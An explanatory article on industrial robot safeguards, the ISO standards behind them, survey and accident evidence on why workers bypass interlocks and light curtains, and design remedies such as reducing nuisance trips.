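# Robot safeguards that preserve output and remove the motive for bypass

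## What does a robot safeguard do, and what counts as bypassing it?

Robot safeguards are the fences, doors and sensors that keep people away from an industrial robot while it can hurt them. The robot is a programmable arm with at least three axes of movement, often strong and fast enough to kill. Some safeguards physically hold people back, and others detect a person and stop the machine. A stopped robot produces nothing, so workers who need to keep a line running sometimes bypass the safeguard, which means they deliberately make it ineffective.

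Engineers have tried to remove the motive to bypass safeguards. Some robots slow down as a person approaches and stop only when the person is very close. Other designs predict where people will move, let material pass a sensor that would stop the robot for a person, or restart the robot without a manual reset. All of these designs are meant to increase output while the safeguard stays on. Whether workers then bypass it less is a separate question, as is how the designs affect safety when the robot's own software fails, since a safeguard also limits the harm that faulty software can cause.

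### A worker enters the cell

A robot might lift stamped metal parts off a conveyor and set them in a welding fixture. The robot, the machinery around it, the space people must stay out of and the protective measures together make up a robot cell. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) defined the term roughly this way in a draft of its robot standard.

A steel fence surrounds most of this cell. It is a fixed guard, which means it has no moving parts and removing a panel takes tools. The fence has a door for people and an opening for the conveyor. A light curtain covers the conveyor opening. It consists of two posts with a row of light beams between them, and it sends a stop signal when something interrupts a beam. Inside the cell, a laser scanner sweeps a flat fan of light over the floor at shin height and detects people by the light their legs reflect.

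When a part jams in the fixture, a worker opens an interlocked door and goes in to pull it out. A switch on the door signals to the control system whether the door is closed. ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery — Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2024), sets the rules for such doors. The dangerous movements cannot run until the door is closed, and opening it while they are running triggers a stop command. If the worker could reach the arm before it stops, the designer adds guard locking, which holds the door shut until the danger has passed.

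She could also have squeezed in beside the conveyor. She would have broken the light curtain's beams, and the robot would still have stopped. But a light curtain can't physically block anything. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to safe machine controls from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of flying debris, which only a physical guard can stop. A curtain also doesn't slow a person down, so it must be far enough from the robot for the arm to stop before anyone can reach the arm.

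The door or the curtain triggers a protective stop, after which work can resume. The drives can carry out the stop in several ways, which affect how quickly the robot can restart. They can immediately cut the energy that lets the motors turn, which engineers call safe torque off. For a gentler stop, they can brake the arm under control and cut the energy once it stands still. They can also brake the arm and stay powered, holding it in place while a safety function monitors that it does not move. This last method suits short interruptions because the robot can resume work without powering up its drives again.

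A person who notices trouble can trigger an emergency stop by pressing the red button on the cell's control panel. DGUV classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not a safeguard, meant for when the guards and sensors have failed or somebody has bypassed them. Robots also have a normal stop, which halts them at the end of a task.

### What must happen before the robot moves again

The worker pulls out the part, leaves the cell and shuts the door. Under ISO 14119, closing and locking a guard permits the dangerous movements but does not by itself start them, so nothing moves yet. She presses a reset button outside the fence, which clears the stop. DGUV describes the manual reset as an acknowledgement that the area behind the safeguard is empty. She then gives a second command, the restart, and the arm begins to move.

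These steps matter because a second worker may still be crouching behind the fixture. The door switch can't detect him, and neither can the curtain once he is past it. The ISO (2024) standard on where to place safeguards requires designers to consider whether a person could be between the safeguard and the hazard. The floor-level scanner covers part of that space, and the first worker has to check the rest by looking around the cell.

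On 18 June 2016 the assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a plant in Cusseta, Alabama, that stamps metal parts for Hyundai and Kia. Regina Allen Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, went into a robot station with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her to death, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016).

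The company later pleaded guilty to a willful violation of the federal lockout/tagout rule, and a judge ordered it to pay $1.5 million (Insurance Journal, 2020). Under lockout/tagout, a worker isolates the machine from its energy supply and puts her own lock and tag on the isolator before she goes in. The machine has no power until she comes out and removes the lock, so unlike a reset button, the lock doesn't depend on somebody checking that the cell is empty. Locking out takes longer than opening a door, which is a problem on a line that jams several times a shift.

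### What "safety-rated" means

Any switch can fail. A faulty door switch might stop the robot for no reason, and the plant loses some output, or it might let the robot keep running with the door open, and somebody may die. Engineers call the second kind a dangerous failure. A part is safety-rated when its makers have built and assessed it to keep dangerous failures below a stated rate.

The rate applies to a whole safety function, for example "stop the arm when the door opens", which runs from the sensor through the logic to the drives. In ISO 13849-1, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), there are five performance levels for such functions, from a (the weakest) to e. Each corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. DGUV's guide, written for the 2015 edition, gives these bands:

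| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure, at 8,760 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The figures are easier to understand for a large number of machines. If 1,000 cells run round the clock with a door function at the weak end of level d, about nine of those functions will fail dangerously in a year. At the strong end, about one will. Such a failure can injure someone only if a person opens the door before the fault is found.

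The dangerous failure rates of the parts add up. As an invented example, suppose the door switch and the logic each fail dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour and each drive at 2 × 10⁻⁷. A safety function that has to stop five drives then has a total rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level c. If just two of the drives can hurt a person standing at that door, DGUV recommends leaving the other three out of the safety function. The total then falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the rate requirement for level d.

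How good a function has to be depends on the risk. DGUV explains the usual method, a decision tree that branches on three factors: whether the likely injury is reversible, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they can realistically get out of the way. In the welding cell, the injury could be fatal and the arm is too fast to dodge. If workers enter only a couple of times per shift and stay briefly, the tree leads to level d. If they enter more than once every 15 minutes, it leads to level e. So a cell that jams constantly needs a better safeguard, and workers also lose the most time to the safeguard there.

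The failure rate doesn't cover design mistakes, including software faults, because counting worn-out components won't reveal them. A performance level therefore also requires measures against these mistakes during development. The failure rate also doesn't account for what people do. A door function that meets level e on paper protects nobody if somebody has bypassed the switch.

### The planner and the safety layer

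A machine's controls have one part that runs normal operation and another that carries out the safety functions. DGUV notes that the first part is generally much larger. The two parts differ in function, but they can sit in the same cabinet or even share hardware.

The most important piece of a robot's ordinary part is the planner, the software that chooses the robot's tasks and motions. In the welding cell, the planner is a fixed program written by an engineer. In other cells, it may be a learned model that works out each movement from camera images. The safety layer consists of the functions beneath the planner that can slow or stop the robot regardless of the planner's commands. These functions include safe torque off; safely-limited speed, which keeps a motor from exceeding a set speed; and safely-limited position, which keeps it from moving outside a set range.

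Suppose a programming error, bad training or outside interference causes the planner to command a full-speed swing while the worker has her arms in the fixture. Because the door is open, the safety layer keeps the motors from moving. This works even if nobody foresaw the command or understands why the planner issued it.

The bound is the limit that the safety layer places on the harm from any planner command. For this cell, it might include rules that the arm does not move while the door is open and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second in setup mode. Every bound depends on assumptions. This one holds only if the door switch works, somebody entered the speed limit correctly, and the arm stops as quickly as it did when engineers measured it. A bound also covers only the harms that somebody wrote a safety function for. A limit on arm speed, for example, does not prevent the gripper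 from opening at the wrong moment and dropping a hot part on someone's foot.

The safety layer is not fully separate from the planner, because the planner can affect which performance level the designer chooses. DGUV explains that a designer may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is improbable. Good reliability data for the ordinary controls, which are not safety-rated, is one reason to judge it improbable. This seems reasonable for a fixed program on proven hardware, but for a learned planner it is hard to see where the evidence would come from. A designer who lowers the level anyway makes the strength of the safety layer depend on the good behaviour of the planner it is supposed to contain.

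### What counts as a bypass

Standards call bypassing "defeat". ISO 14119 defines it as any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables an interlock so that people use the machine in a way its designer did not intend or "without the necessary protective measures". These objects include ordinary workshop tools and untracked spare keys. The definition is about interlocks, but the same idea applies to light curtains and scanners.

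A bypass can be temporary or permanent. For example, a technician who wants to see why parts keep jamming might override the door switch, watch the robot run for ten minutes with the door open, and then restore the switch. A bypass is permanent when, for example, somebody disconnected a light curtain months ago and the cell has run every shift since. Permanent bypasses expose more people for longer, including some who don't know the curtain is disconnected.

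Many things look like bypasses but are not. Opening the door to stop the robot is using the safeguard. Muting, in which the controls automatically suspend a light curtain while a pallet passes through it, is a function that the designer built in and assessed. The same is true of a setup mode in which a technician stands near a slow-moving arm and holds down an enabling switch. Skipping lockout, the offence in the Ajin case, means omitting a procedure, and the published accounts do not mention a bypassed guard.

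A bypass makes one of the bound's assumptions false. If someone overrides the door switch, the safety layer treats the door as closed and permits full production speed. The technician's safety then depends on the planner keeping the arm's motion safe and on whoever is near the emergency stop. Bypassing is common enough that ISO 14119 has a whole clause on reducing the motive for it.

### The standards

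Six documents supply most of the rules:

- ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce the risks of any machine. The 2010 edition is being replaced: DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the German standards institute, is a draft of the revision, with comments due by 14 September 2026.
- ISO 13849-1 (fourth edition, 2023) covers safety functions and performance levels.
- ISO 13855 (third edition, 2024) covers how far from the hazard a safeguard must stand.
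- ISO 14119 (third edition, 2024) covers interlocks on guards and the motive to defeat them.
- ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots, and ISO revised both parts in 2025. Part 1, from ISO (2025), deals with the robot alone. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), deals with the finished cell.
- ISO/TS 15066 (2016) is a technical specification for applications in which people and robots share a space. Most of its requirements are now in part 2 of ISO 10218.

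When a standard for a particular type of machine conflicts with a general one, the particular standard takes precedence, so engineers follow ISO 10218 for robots. Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and for dated references only the cited edition applies. An engineer who follows the 2025 robot standard exactly therefore places light curtains by rules that ISO has replaced.

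## How often are safeguards bypassed, and for what reasons?

Nobody counts bypassed safeguards. A worker who has overridden a door switch can usually restore it before an inspector arrives, and Germany's accident statistics had no code for bypassing when researchers there looked for one. The available numbers come mostly from estimates by safety staff, plus a few collections of cases.

### The 37% figure

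The best-known figure, 37%, comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006), a study for HVBG, the federation of statutory accident insurers that later became part of DGUV. The study used two questionnaires rather than a full inspection of workplaces because the metalworking insurers alone covered some 133,000 firms.

The first questionnaire was short and went to insurers' inspectors, company safety specialists and people on the insurers' training courses, who returned 940 copies. The second was long and covered one machine at a time. Inspectors filled it in after they found a bypassed safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out, and this produced 202 cases.

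The 37% comes from the short questionnaire, which asked people what percentage of safeguards on machines they thought were permanently bypassed, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%. The figure can't come from those 202 machines, which were all in the sample because somebody had bypassed their safeguards.

The 37% figure is a share of safeguards, but not every source reports it that way. HVBG's press release, on DGUV's website, gives it as "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines", but the wording of the questionnaire shows that people were not estimating a share of machines. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, who had worked on the study, give it as a share of protective equipment in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (2006). DGUV later gave it as a share of safeguards on metalworking machines.

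The share of machines with a bypassed safeguard can be much larger than the share of safeguards bypassed. Suppose every machine has two safeguards and workers have bypassed 37% of all safeguards. If the bypasses always come in pairs, 37% of machines are affected. If no machine has more than one, 74% are. The "at least" in the press release would be correct in either case, but the study covered metalworking, not all of industry.

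Respondents' estimates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 20.0 percentage points, about as large as the averages. Company safety specialists put the total at 32% and inspectors at 38%. It is hard to say which group was closer, since the specialists know their own plant better but may also think too well of it. Adding the two averages is a little unreliable too, because respondents could count the same safeguard under both headings.

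### The 2020 to 2022 survey

DGUV's research institute, IFA, ran another survey on bypassing between 2020 and 2022. It handed out the questionnaire at trade fairs and seminars and advertised it in journals and on social media. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports 839 responses to the 16 questions, which took less than five minutes to answer. Just under 70% of respondents were safety professionals, and 71% had more than ten years' experience.

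On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, temporarily for certain tasks on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In a plant with 50 machines, that would mean five with a permanently bypassed safeguard and eight or nine with one bypassed only for certain tasks.

These estimates also varied widely. The average estimate was 39.6% in wood and metalworking, 22.4% in the chemical industry and 23.6% in the group that includes energy, textiles and electrical products. It was 37.1% in firms with fewer than 50 employees and 23.1% in those with 250 or more. Over half of the respondents worked in or for large firms, so a sample with more small firms would probably have given a higher overall estimate.

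The survey's main weakness is its open recruitment. People who answer an advertisement about bypassing probably care about the subject already. The estimate could be too high if they care because they see bypassing every week, or too low if they work for unusually careful employers.

The first study's 37% is a share of safeguards in metalworking, and the second study's 27% is a share of machines across many industries, so we can't conclude from these figures that bypassing fell.

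### Accidents

In the IFA survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypassed safeguard in a company they worked for or supervised, and a further 27.1% knew of a near accident. These are shares of people who have ever come across such a case, not accident rates. A consultant with forty client firms has many more chances to hear of one than a safety officer in a single workshop.

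Respondents to HVBG's short questionnaire in 2006 estimated that bypassing causes 24.8% of all accidents at machines, but they disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 24.6 percentage points. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) also says experts believe bypassing causes a little over a quarter of these accidents. These figures don't measure how often safeguards are bypassed.

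Accident investigations are more reliable evidence because investigators examined what had happened. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020), a doctoral thesis from Montreal, brings several of them together. In Quebec, 14 of 106 reports (13%) on accidents with moving machine parts involved a bypassed safeguard. A British study of computer-controlled machine tools found bypassed interlocks in 11 of 23 accidents in one database and 15 of 20 in another. These shares vary so much that a single percentage for all machines would probably be misleading.

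### Tasks that lead to bypassing

Respondents to the IFA survey most often named fault clearance (63.3%), setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%) as the tasks for which people bypass safeguards. HVBG's results were similar. When asked to tick the three worst of 15 activities, 423 of 939 respondents chose clearing faults on the machine, 372 chose setup, and only 143 chose automatic running, the machine's normal working mode.

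All of these jobs require the worker to watch the machine move, often from close by, but the safeguard is meant to stop it when somebody is close. DGUV notes that staff have an incentive to bypass the safeguard if the manufacturer has not provided a safe mode for such work, or if the mode is inadequate.

The 202 examined cases seem to show a different pattern, with automatic running coming up 100 times and setup 101. One explanation is that people bypass a safeguard for an awkward job and then leave it bypassed. Apfeld and colleagues found that in 69% of the cases nobody had undone the bypass for automatic running, although about 90% of the bypasses were quick to undo. The way inspectors found their cases exaggerates this somewhat, because a visit will rarely coincide with a ten-minute bypass but can find one that has been in place for months.

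Still, workers may leave a bypass in place because of the time it takes to make one, which was about 12 minutes on average, according to 97 answers. Another 68 people estimated how much longer it takes to clear a fault with the safeguard working, and their average was 59%. If a fault takes 10 minutes to clear with the safeguard off, the bypass saves about 6 minutes, so it saves time overall only if it stays in place for the next two faults as well. These are crude averages (some people answered zero and one answered 600%), and plugging a spare actuator into a door switch takes much less than 12 minutes. But a worker who has rewired something has little reason to undo it soon afterward.

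### Reasons people give

When Suva, a Swiss accident insurer, found bypassed safeguards during surprise inspections, it asked people why they had bypassed them. Haghighi reports the results from a 2007 article by Zimmermann, based on 219 inspections and 149 replies. The percentages convert to whole numbers of replies that total 149, so each reply seems to have been counted under only one reason.

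| Reason given to Suva | Share of replies | Replies (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 22.8% | 34 |
| Unsuitable machine | 15.4% | 23 |
| Poor ergonomics | 15.4% | 23 |
| Convenience | 13.4% | 20 |
| Ignoring or underestimating the risk | 11.4% | 17 |
| Habit | 8.7% | 13 |
| Did not know | 6.7% | 10 |
| Ordered or tolerated | 6.0% | 9 |

The answers need some caution because people who have just been caught may prefer to blame the machine. The last row looks especially low, given that the company tolerated the bypass in nearly 60% of HVBG's 202 cases. Perhaps toleration is rarely a reason for bypassing a safeguard and mostly explains why the bypass is still there.

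Time was also the most common reason in Germany. An open question about reasons in the short questionnaire received 1,605 answers. Apfeld and colleagues attributed 43% of them to time (working faster, being under pressure or producing more) and another 15% to convenience.

In the long questionnaire, respondents rated how strongly the safeguard got in the way in the 202 cases, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). A restricted view of the work scored highest, at 2.6, while slowing the work down scored 2.0. This suggests that a safeguard that doesn't slow the work down could still be bypassed because the worker can't see past it. However, most of these machines were machining centres, lathes, presses and milling machines, and many such machines work behind a closed door with a small window. A mesh fence around a robot presumably blocks less of the view.

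In 83% of cases, operators said the bypass benefited the company. They rated the added danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Not all the operators' answers are first-hand, because inspectors could answer for operators who weren't available. Someone who sees a benefit to the company and little danger to themselves has a fairly ordinary reason to bypass a safeguard, even without a taste for risk. Only about 3% called it a sporting challenge.

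### Seventy-two incentives

Haghighi went through the literature and drew up a list of 72 incentives to bypass, in five groups:

- ergonomics, for example a guard that blocks the view or makes the work harder to reach
- productivity, for example a safeguard that slows the work or has to come off before a task is possible
- behaviour, such as habit or underestimating the risk
- the machine or safeguard itself, such as a switch that is easy to disable, with the tools for it lying around
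- corporate climate, for example managers who look away

False alarms are on the list too, as one incentive among the 72.

In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, Haghighi and colleagues (2020) turned the list of incentives into a spreadsheet and tried it at four companies in Quebec. Five safety practitioners assessed 37 activities on 18 machines. For each safeguard, they recorded whether people were already bypassing it, then marked which incentives applied and whether each had a slight or a significant effect.

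The results list 20 safeguards that people were already bypassing. For 17, the practitioners marked that the task required removing the safeguard, because the machine had no operating mode that allowed the task with it in place. They cited saving time for 11. In this small sample, then, many workers couldn't do the job with the safeguard on, so they weren't weighing safety against speed.

The number of incentives marked depends heavily on the practitioner. The assessor at the horticultural company marked 45 for one task on a conveyor, while the assessor at the paper company marked the same two for six of the eight tasks. Each company had only one assessor, so the list is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for measuring.

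### What is known about robots

None of these surveys gives a bypass rate for robots. HVBG's 202 cases include five robots or robot installations, but the sample contains only bypassed machines, so it can't be used to estimate how common bypassing is on robots. The IFA survey did not break its results down by type of machine. The general figures may still apply to robots, because many robot cells use the same kind of door switch that dominates the HVBG cases. Haghighi also cites an analysis of robot accidents by Charpentier and Sghaier (2012), who traced disabled guards to poorly designed protection and to the lack of special modes for maintenance and troubleshooting. These causes match the findings for other machines, but the analysis doesn't provide a bypass rate.

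The Quebec trial includes one robot cell. The activity was teaching, in which a programmer moves the arm to each position it will need and stores that position so the robot can repeat the sequence later. The programmer has to see exactly where the gripper ends up, which usually means standing near it. The safeguard was a stop function triggered by opening the enclosure or pressing the emergency stop button.

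Haghighi and colleagues report a "High" probability of bypassing for this activity. The spreadsheet gives that rating only if people are already bypassing the safeguard and at least half of the incentives marked have a significant effect, so somebody at this company was already teaching the robot with the safeguard bypassed.

The practitioners marked 16 incentives to bypass for the cell. These included that the safeguard slowed the work, that using it took extra effort, and that people were under pressure to finish. Others were habit, a safeguard that was easy to disable, and managers who ordered, tolerated or ignored bypassing. The practitioners did not mark that the task required removing the safeguard, an incentive that applied to 17 of the 20 bypassed safeguards. So it seems that the programmers could have taught this robot with the safeguard working, but that it would have taken them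 longer.

This is a clear example of a motive that better design might remove, but it comes from one cell at one company. The company also builds robot cells for its customers, and the researchers thought their tool suited machines in production better than machines still under construction. Programmers who set up a new cell spend far more of their time near the arm than the people who later run it.

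## How do false alarms and needless stops encourage bypassing?

A safeguard sometimes stops the robot when nobody is in danger, which is called a nuisance trip. These stops can delay workers even if they never go near the robot. To the people on the line, the stops seem to waste time without any benefit, and bypassing the safeguard prevents them.

### Two kinds of nuisance trip

Some nuisance trips are false detections, in which the sensor reacts to something that isn't a person. Dust can trip a light curtain, and a welding spark or a reflection off a shiny part can trigger a scanner. If a forklift has knocked one of the curtain's posts out of alignment, vibration can be enough to interrupt a beam.

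Other trips occur when the sensor correctly detects a person who is only walking past. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe this problem at cells where a laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot. Each time a passer-by crosses the edge of the monitored area, the robot stops and has to restart. The researchers used a camera to distinguish passers-by from people working at the cell. Passing traffic differed noticeably even between cells of similar size and equipment.

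A more accurate sensor reduces false detections, but it still stops the robot when a passer-by is inside the monitored area. The scanner cannot detect that she is only walking past, and her route can be judged harmless only afterwards, because she could have turned towards the robot.

### Why most stops can be needless

Even a very good sensor can produce mostly needless stops, because people are so rarely in danger. Take an invented cell with a scanner that sweeps the floor every 30 milliseconds, or 960,000 times in an eight-hour shift. Suppose it wrongly reports a person in 4 of every 100,000 sweeps, which gives about 38 false detections. Another 20 stops come from passers-by. Twice in the shift somebody really does walk towards the moving arm, and the scanner catches both of them. As a formula:

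needless share = (N × f + P) / (N × f + P + D)

Suppose a robot stops 60 times: 38 times for false detections, 20 for passers-by who are in no danger, and 2 for people who are. Then 58 of the 60 stops, or 97%, are needless. A scanner with a tenth as many false detections would still stop the robot for the 20 passers-by, so 24 of 26 stops (92%) would be needless. The share rises when workers are careful. If nobody ever walks towards the moving arm, every stop is needless, and the safeguard seems to do nothing except interrupt work.

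Suppose each stop lasts 45 seconds, because somebody has to notice it, walk over, check the cell, press reset and restart the robot. The 58 needless stops take 43.5 minutes, about 9% of the shift. False detections account for 28.5 of those minutes and passers-by for 15. The plant loses 9% of its output only if the rest of the line waits for this robot, but the worker deals with a stop every eight minutes either way.

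In the 2006 German study, making a bypass took about 12 minutes on average. If each stop takes 45 seconds, the worker recovers that time after avoiding 16 stops, a little over two hours into the shift. A bypass for clearing a jam is useful only while the jam lasts, but a false detection can happen at any time during normal production. False detections should therefore motivate permanent bypasses in particular, which are more dangerous.

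The length of each stop, 45 seconds, matters as much as the number of stops. If the robot could safely resume within 5 seconds, the same 58 stops would take up less than 5 minutes a shift.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists call it the "cry-wolf effect" when false alarms make people respond more slowly, or less often, to later alarms that may be real. One possible form is probability matching, in which people respond to about 30% of alarms if 30% of them are correct.

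Two laboratory experiments on driver warnings show how much the type of error can matter. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants had to locate hazards in moving road scenes, helped by a warning sound that did not indicate where the hazard was. In the first experiment, the unreliable warnings came at the wrong time. An early warning still sped up detection by about 400 milliseconds when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In the second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the benefit disappeared even when 80% of the warnings were valid. However, hazards were not equally common in the two experiments, so the false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

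These results apply only partly to robots. A warning sound works only if the driver acts on it, whereas a protective stop halts the arm even if the worker distrusts it or reacts slowly. The experiments also measured how people reacted within seconds, not whether they would disconnect a device after weeks of irritation.

A worker's distrust could still do harm at two points, the reset and the bypass. Workers are supposed to confirm that the cell is empty before they reset the robot, but someone who has found it empty 57 times today may not look very hard the 58th time. The driving experiments may understate the harm from bypassing, because a driver who distrusts one warning can still heed the next, while a disconnected scanner won't stop the robot for anybody, including the two people who walk towards it.

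### Evidence from workplaces

At a brick production site, dust from the bricks kept interrupting a machine, and somebody disabled its safety light beam. Haghighi takes the example from Chinniah (2015), whose *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts of machinery* examined 106 accident reports from Quebec, 75 of them on fatal accidents.

Most other accident studies can't confirm the link because they count bypassing without recording what led to it. Haghighi reviewed 22 studies in which bypassing contributed to accidents or was found during site visits. One of them, by Charpentier, covers 457 French accidents with automated machinery. Chinniah reports from that study that, where people were hurt despite having guards, bypassed guards account for 30% and malfunctioning guards for 15%. If workers had bypassed a guard because it kept malfunctioning, the accident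 would presumably be counted under bypassing and the malfunction would not appear in the figures.

Swedish research by Döös and Backström found that operators had disengaged or circumvented a safety device in 12 of 75 automation accidents, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Moving Parts of Machines* (2011). The article adds that when production is repeatedly disturbed, even minor inconveniences can lead people to stop using safety devices. It describes the operators as often ambitious and unwilling to accept the delay of correcting a disturbance by the proper procedure. However, the typical disturbance in this research was a stuck or misplaced workpiece, not a trip by the safeguard. The finding suggests that frequent interruptions make people less patient with safeguards. Nuisance trips could plausibly have the same effect, but this research isn't direct evidence of that.

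Haghighi also counted how often the literature mentions each of the 72 incentives to bypass. Unreliable safeguards, including false alarms, trips and restarts, came third with 7 of 168 mentions, behind the need to remove the safeguard for the task (13) and poor visibility (11). The seven mentions come from only six works. Two of these are by the same pair of researchers or their handbook sources, and one is an international standard rather than an observation of workers. Another says only that people bypass safeguards "to avoid interruptions", which is vague. The count shows that safety specialists consider the problem real, but it doesn't measure how many bypasses the problem causes.

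Some evidence also suggests that false alarms and needless stops do not play a large role in bypassing. In the Quebec trial in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, safety practitioners could mark unreliability as an incentive to bypass for any of 37 activities, and they marked it for none. People were already bypassing one of the safeguards, a light curtain on a machine that wraps bags in plastic. The assessor marked 41 incentives for bypassing it, including slower work and disturbed production, but not unreliability. Someone who marked that many incentives would probably have marked unreliability too if dust had been tripping the curtain.

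These answers could still include stops caused by passers-by. The listed incentive covers safeguards that fail or give false alarms, but a light curtain is working correctly when it stops the machine for a real person. An assessor would more likely record such stops as disturbing production. Similarly, the reasons workers gave Suva's inspectors in Switzerland have no separate entry for false alarms, but "saving time" could include them.

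False trips have led workers to bypass safeguards in at least one well-described case, and the output lost to needless stops gives them a strong reason to do so. It is unclear how common this is. Comparing bypassing on the same machines before and after the false trips were fixed would be more useful than listing more incentives.

### Remedies for false detections

The best remedy is to remove the cause of the false alarms. A plant can extract the dust, clean the scanner's window, realign the posts or put a screen between the sensor and the welding sparks. None of these changes slows the safeguard's response. Moving the sensor is also cheap, but the new position may leave a blind spot, for example behind the fixture.

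If the interference can't be removed, the sensor has to filter out some of it, and it may then also miss a person. Suppose the scanner's readings from dusty air and from a dark trouser leg follow bell curves centered on 0 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 1. A detection threshold of 3.94 produces the 38 false detections per shift in the earlier example, and the scanner misses the leg in about one sweep out of 900. Raising the threshold to 4.5 cuts the false detections to about 3 per shift, but the scanner then misses the leg in about one sweep out of 160. People on the line will notice the drop in false detections but not the increase in misses. If complaints from production are the only feedback, whoever sets the threshold will gradually raise it, making the scanner more likely to miss a person.

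Multiple evaluation is a gentler filter that stops the robot only if the scanner detects something in several sweeps in a row. If false detections were independent, requiring two sweeps would reduce false stops from 38 a shift to about one in 650 shifts. Sparks may be close to independent, but dust isn't, because a cloud that affects one sweep will usually still be there for the next. To outlast a quarter-second puff of dust, the scanner would need ten sweeps in a row, which delays every stop by 0.27 seconds. A missed sweep also restarts the count and delays the stop further. At one miss in 160 sweeps, this would happen in about 6% of ten-sweep counts.

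The person and the robot both keep moving during the delay, so Bajrami and colleagues' formula for the size of the monitored area adds the distance both cover in that time. With the person walking at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moving at 1 metre per second, a delay of 0.27 seconds adds 0.7 metres. For a light curtain in front of a fixed danger zone, only the person's approach counts. A flyer by the International Social Security Association, ISSA (2011), multiplies the total reaction time by 1,600 or 2,000 millimetres per second, so the curtain would have to be 430 to 540 millimetres further back for the same delay. A filter that ignores small objects also requires more distance, because a hand can reach further through the curtain before tripping it.

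The filter uses up the safety margin unless somebody moves the curtain or enlarges the monitored area. A larger area may catch more passers-by. In one of Bajrami and colleagues' cells, the monitored area reached 1.74 metres from the robot, and adding 0.7 metres would extend it to 2.44 metres. If a walkway ran 2 metres from the robot, the filter would prevent dust trips, but the robot would now stop for everyone who walked by.

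### Remedies for harmless passers-by

Filtering out passers-by would also hide people who are in danger. The plant can instead move the walkway, or put up a fence on the side where nobody needs access. It can also shrink the monitored area, but then the robot has to brake harder or move more slowly. Bajrami and colleagues point out that heavy arms often can't brake harder because of the strain on the drives, the fixture and the workpiece, so they have to move more slowly. The best compromise depends on how many people walk past.

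### A learned safety monitor

Software that recognises obstacles better might reduce false detections without the added delay. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot they built to solder cables to electric motors in a South Korean factory. Their first safety monitor used hand-written rules and produced many false detections in the cluttered workspace. They replaced it with a neural network that detects occupied space from 3D laser measurements. The robot slows when something enters an outer zone and stops when it enters an inner one. The robot ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and made 108 motors.

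Stops and slowdowns still took time. A motor took 159 seconds on average without them, so 108 motors should have taken about 4 hours and 46 minutes. The run took about 24 minutes longer. That extra time, nearly 8% of the run, was spent on material handling and on slowing or pausing for people. Much of it was presumably necessary, because workers were reaching in to load parts and take out finished motors.

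The learned monitor is not safety-certified. A drop in false positives is easy to see on a factory floor, but certification depends on how often the monitor overlooks a person. Five hours with no injury is very little evidence about that, since even the weakest performance level allows at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

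## What must designers do about the motive to bypass?

Fixing false alarms removes one motive to bypass a safeguard, but many others come from the design of the machine. The designer decides whether a worker can see the fixture through the fence, and whether clearing a jam takes five seconds or a minute. Several standards and EU law therefore require designers to consider bypassing before a machine goes on sale. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, has the most detailed procedure.

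### The ISO 14119 procedure

Fortress' *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an article by a maker of interlocks, describes four steps:

1. Apply the basic rules for choosing and mounting the interlock.
2. Ask whether anyone will foreseeably have a motive to bypass it. If not, stop here.
3. If someone will, remove or reduce the motive by changing the design or adding special operating modes, for example for setting up, finding faults or watching the process. If this works, stop here.
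4. If a motive is still foreseeable, make the interlock harder to bypass.

In the welding cell, the interlock has a switch on the fence and an actuator on the door, such as a metal tongue or a magnet, which operates the switch when the door closes. The basic rules cover how to mount them. For example, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the switch must not double as a doorstop unless its maker intended that, because the impact could damage it. The rules also restrict the simplest non-contact switches, which are uncoded and can react to something other than their own actuator. According to Fortress, a designer may use these switches only if it is foreseeable that nobody will bypass them.

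Workers in this cell have a motive to bypass the interlock, because every jam means a reset and a restart. The designer could improve the fixture so that parts jam less often, or add a mode that lets workers watch the arm move slowly with the door open. If workers would still gain from a bypass, the designer has to make the interlock harder to defeat.

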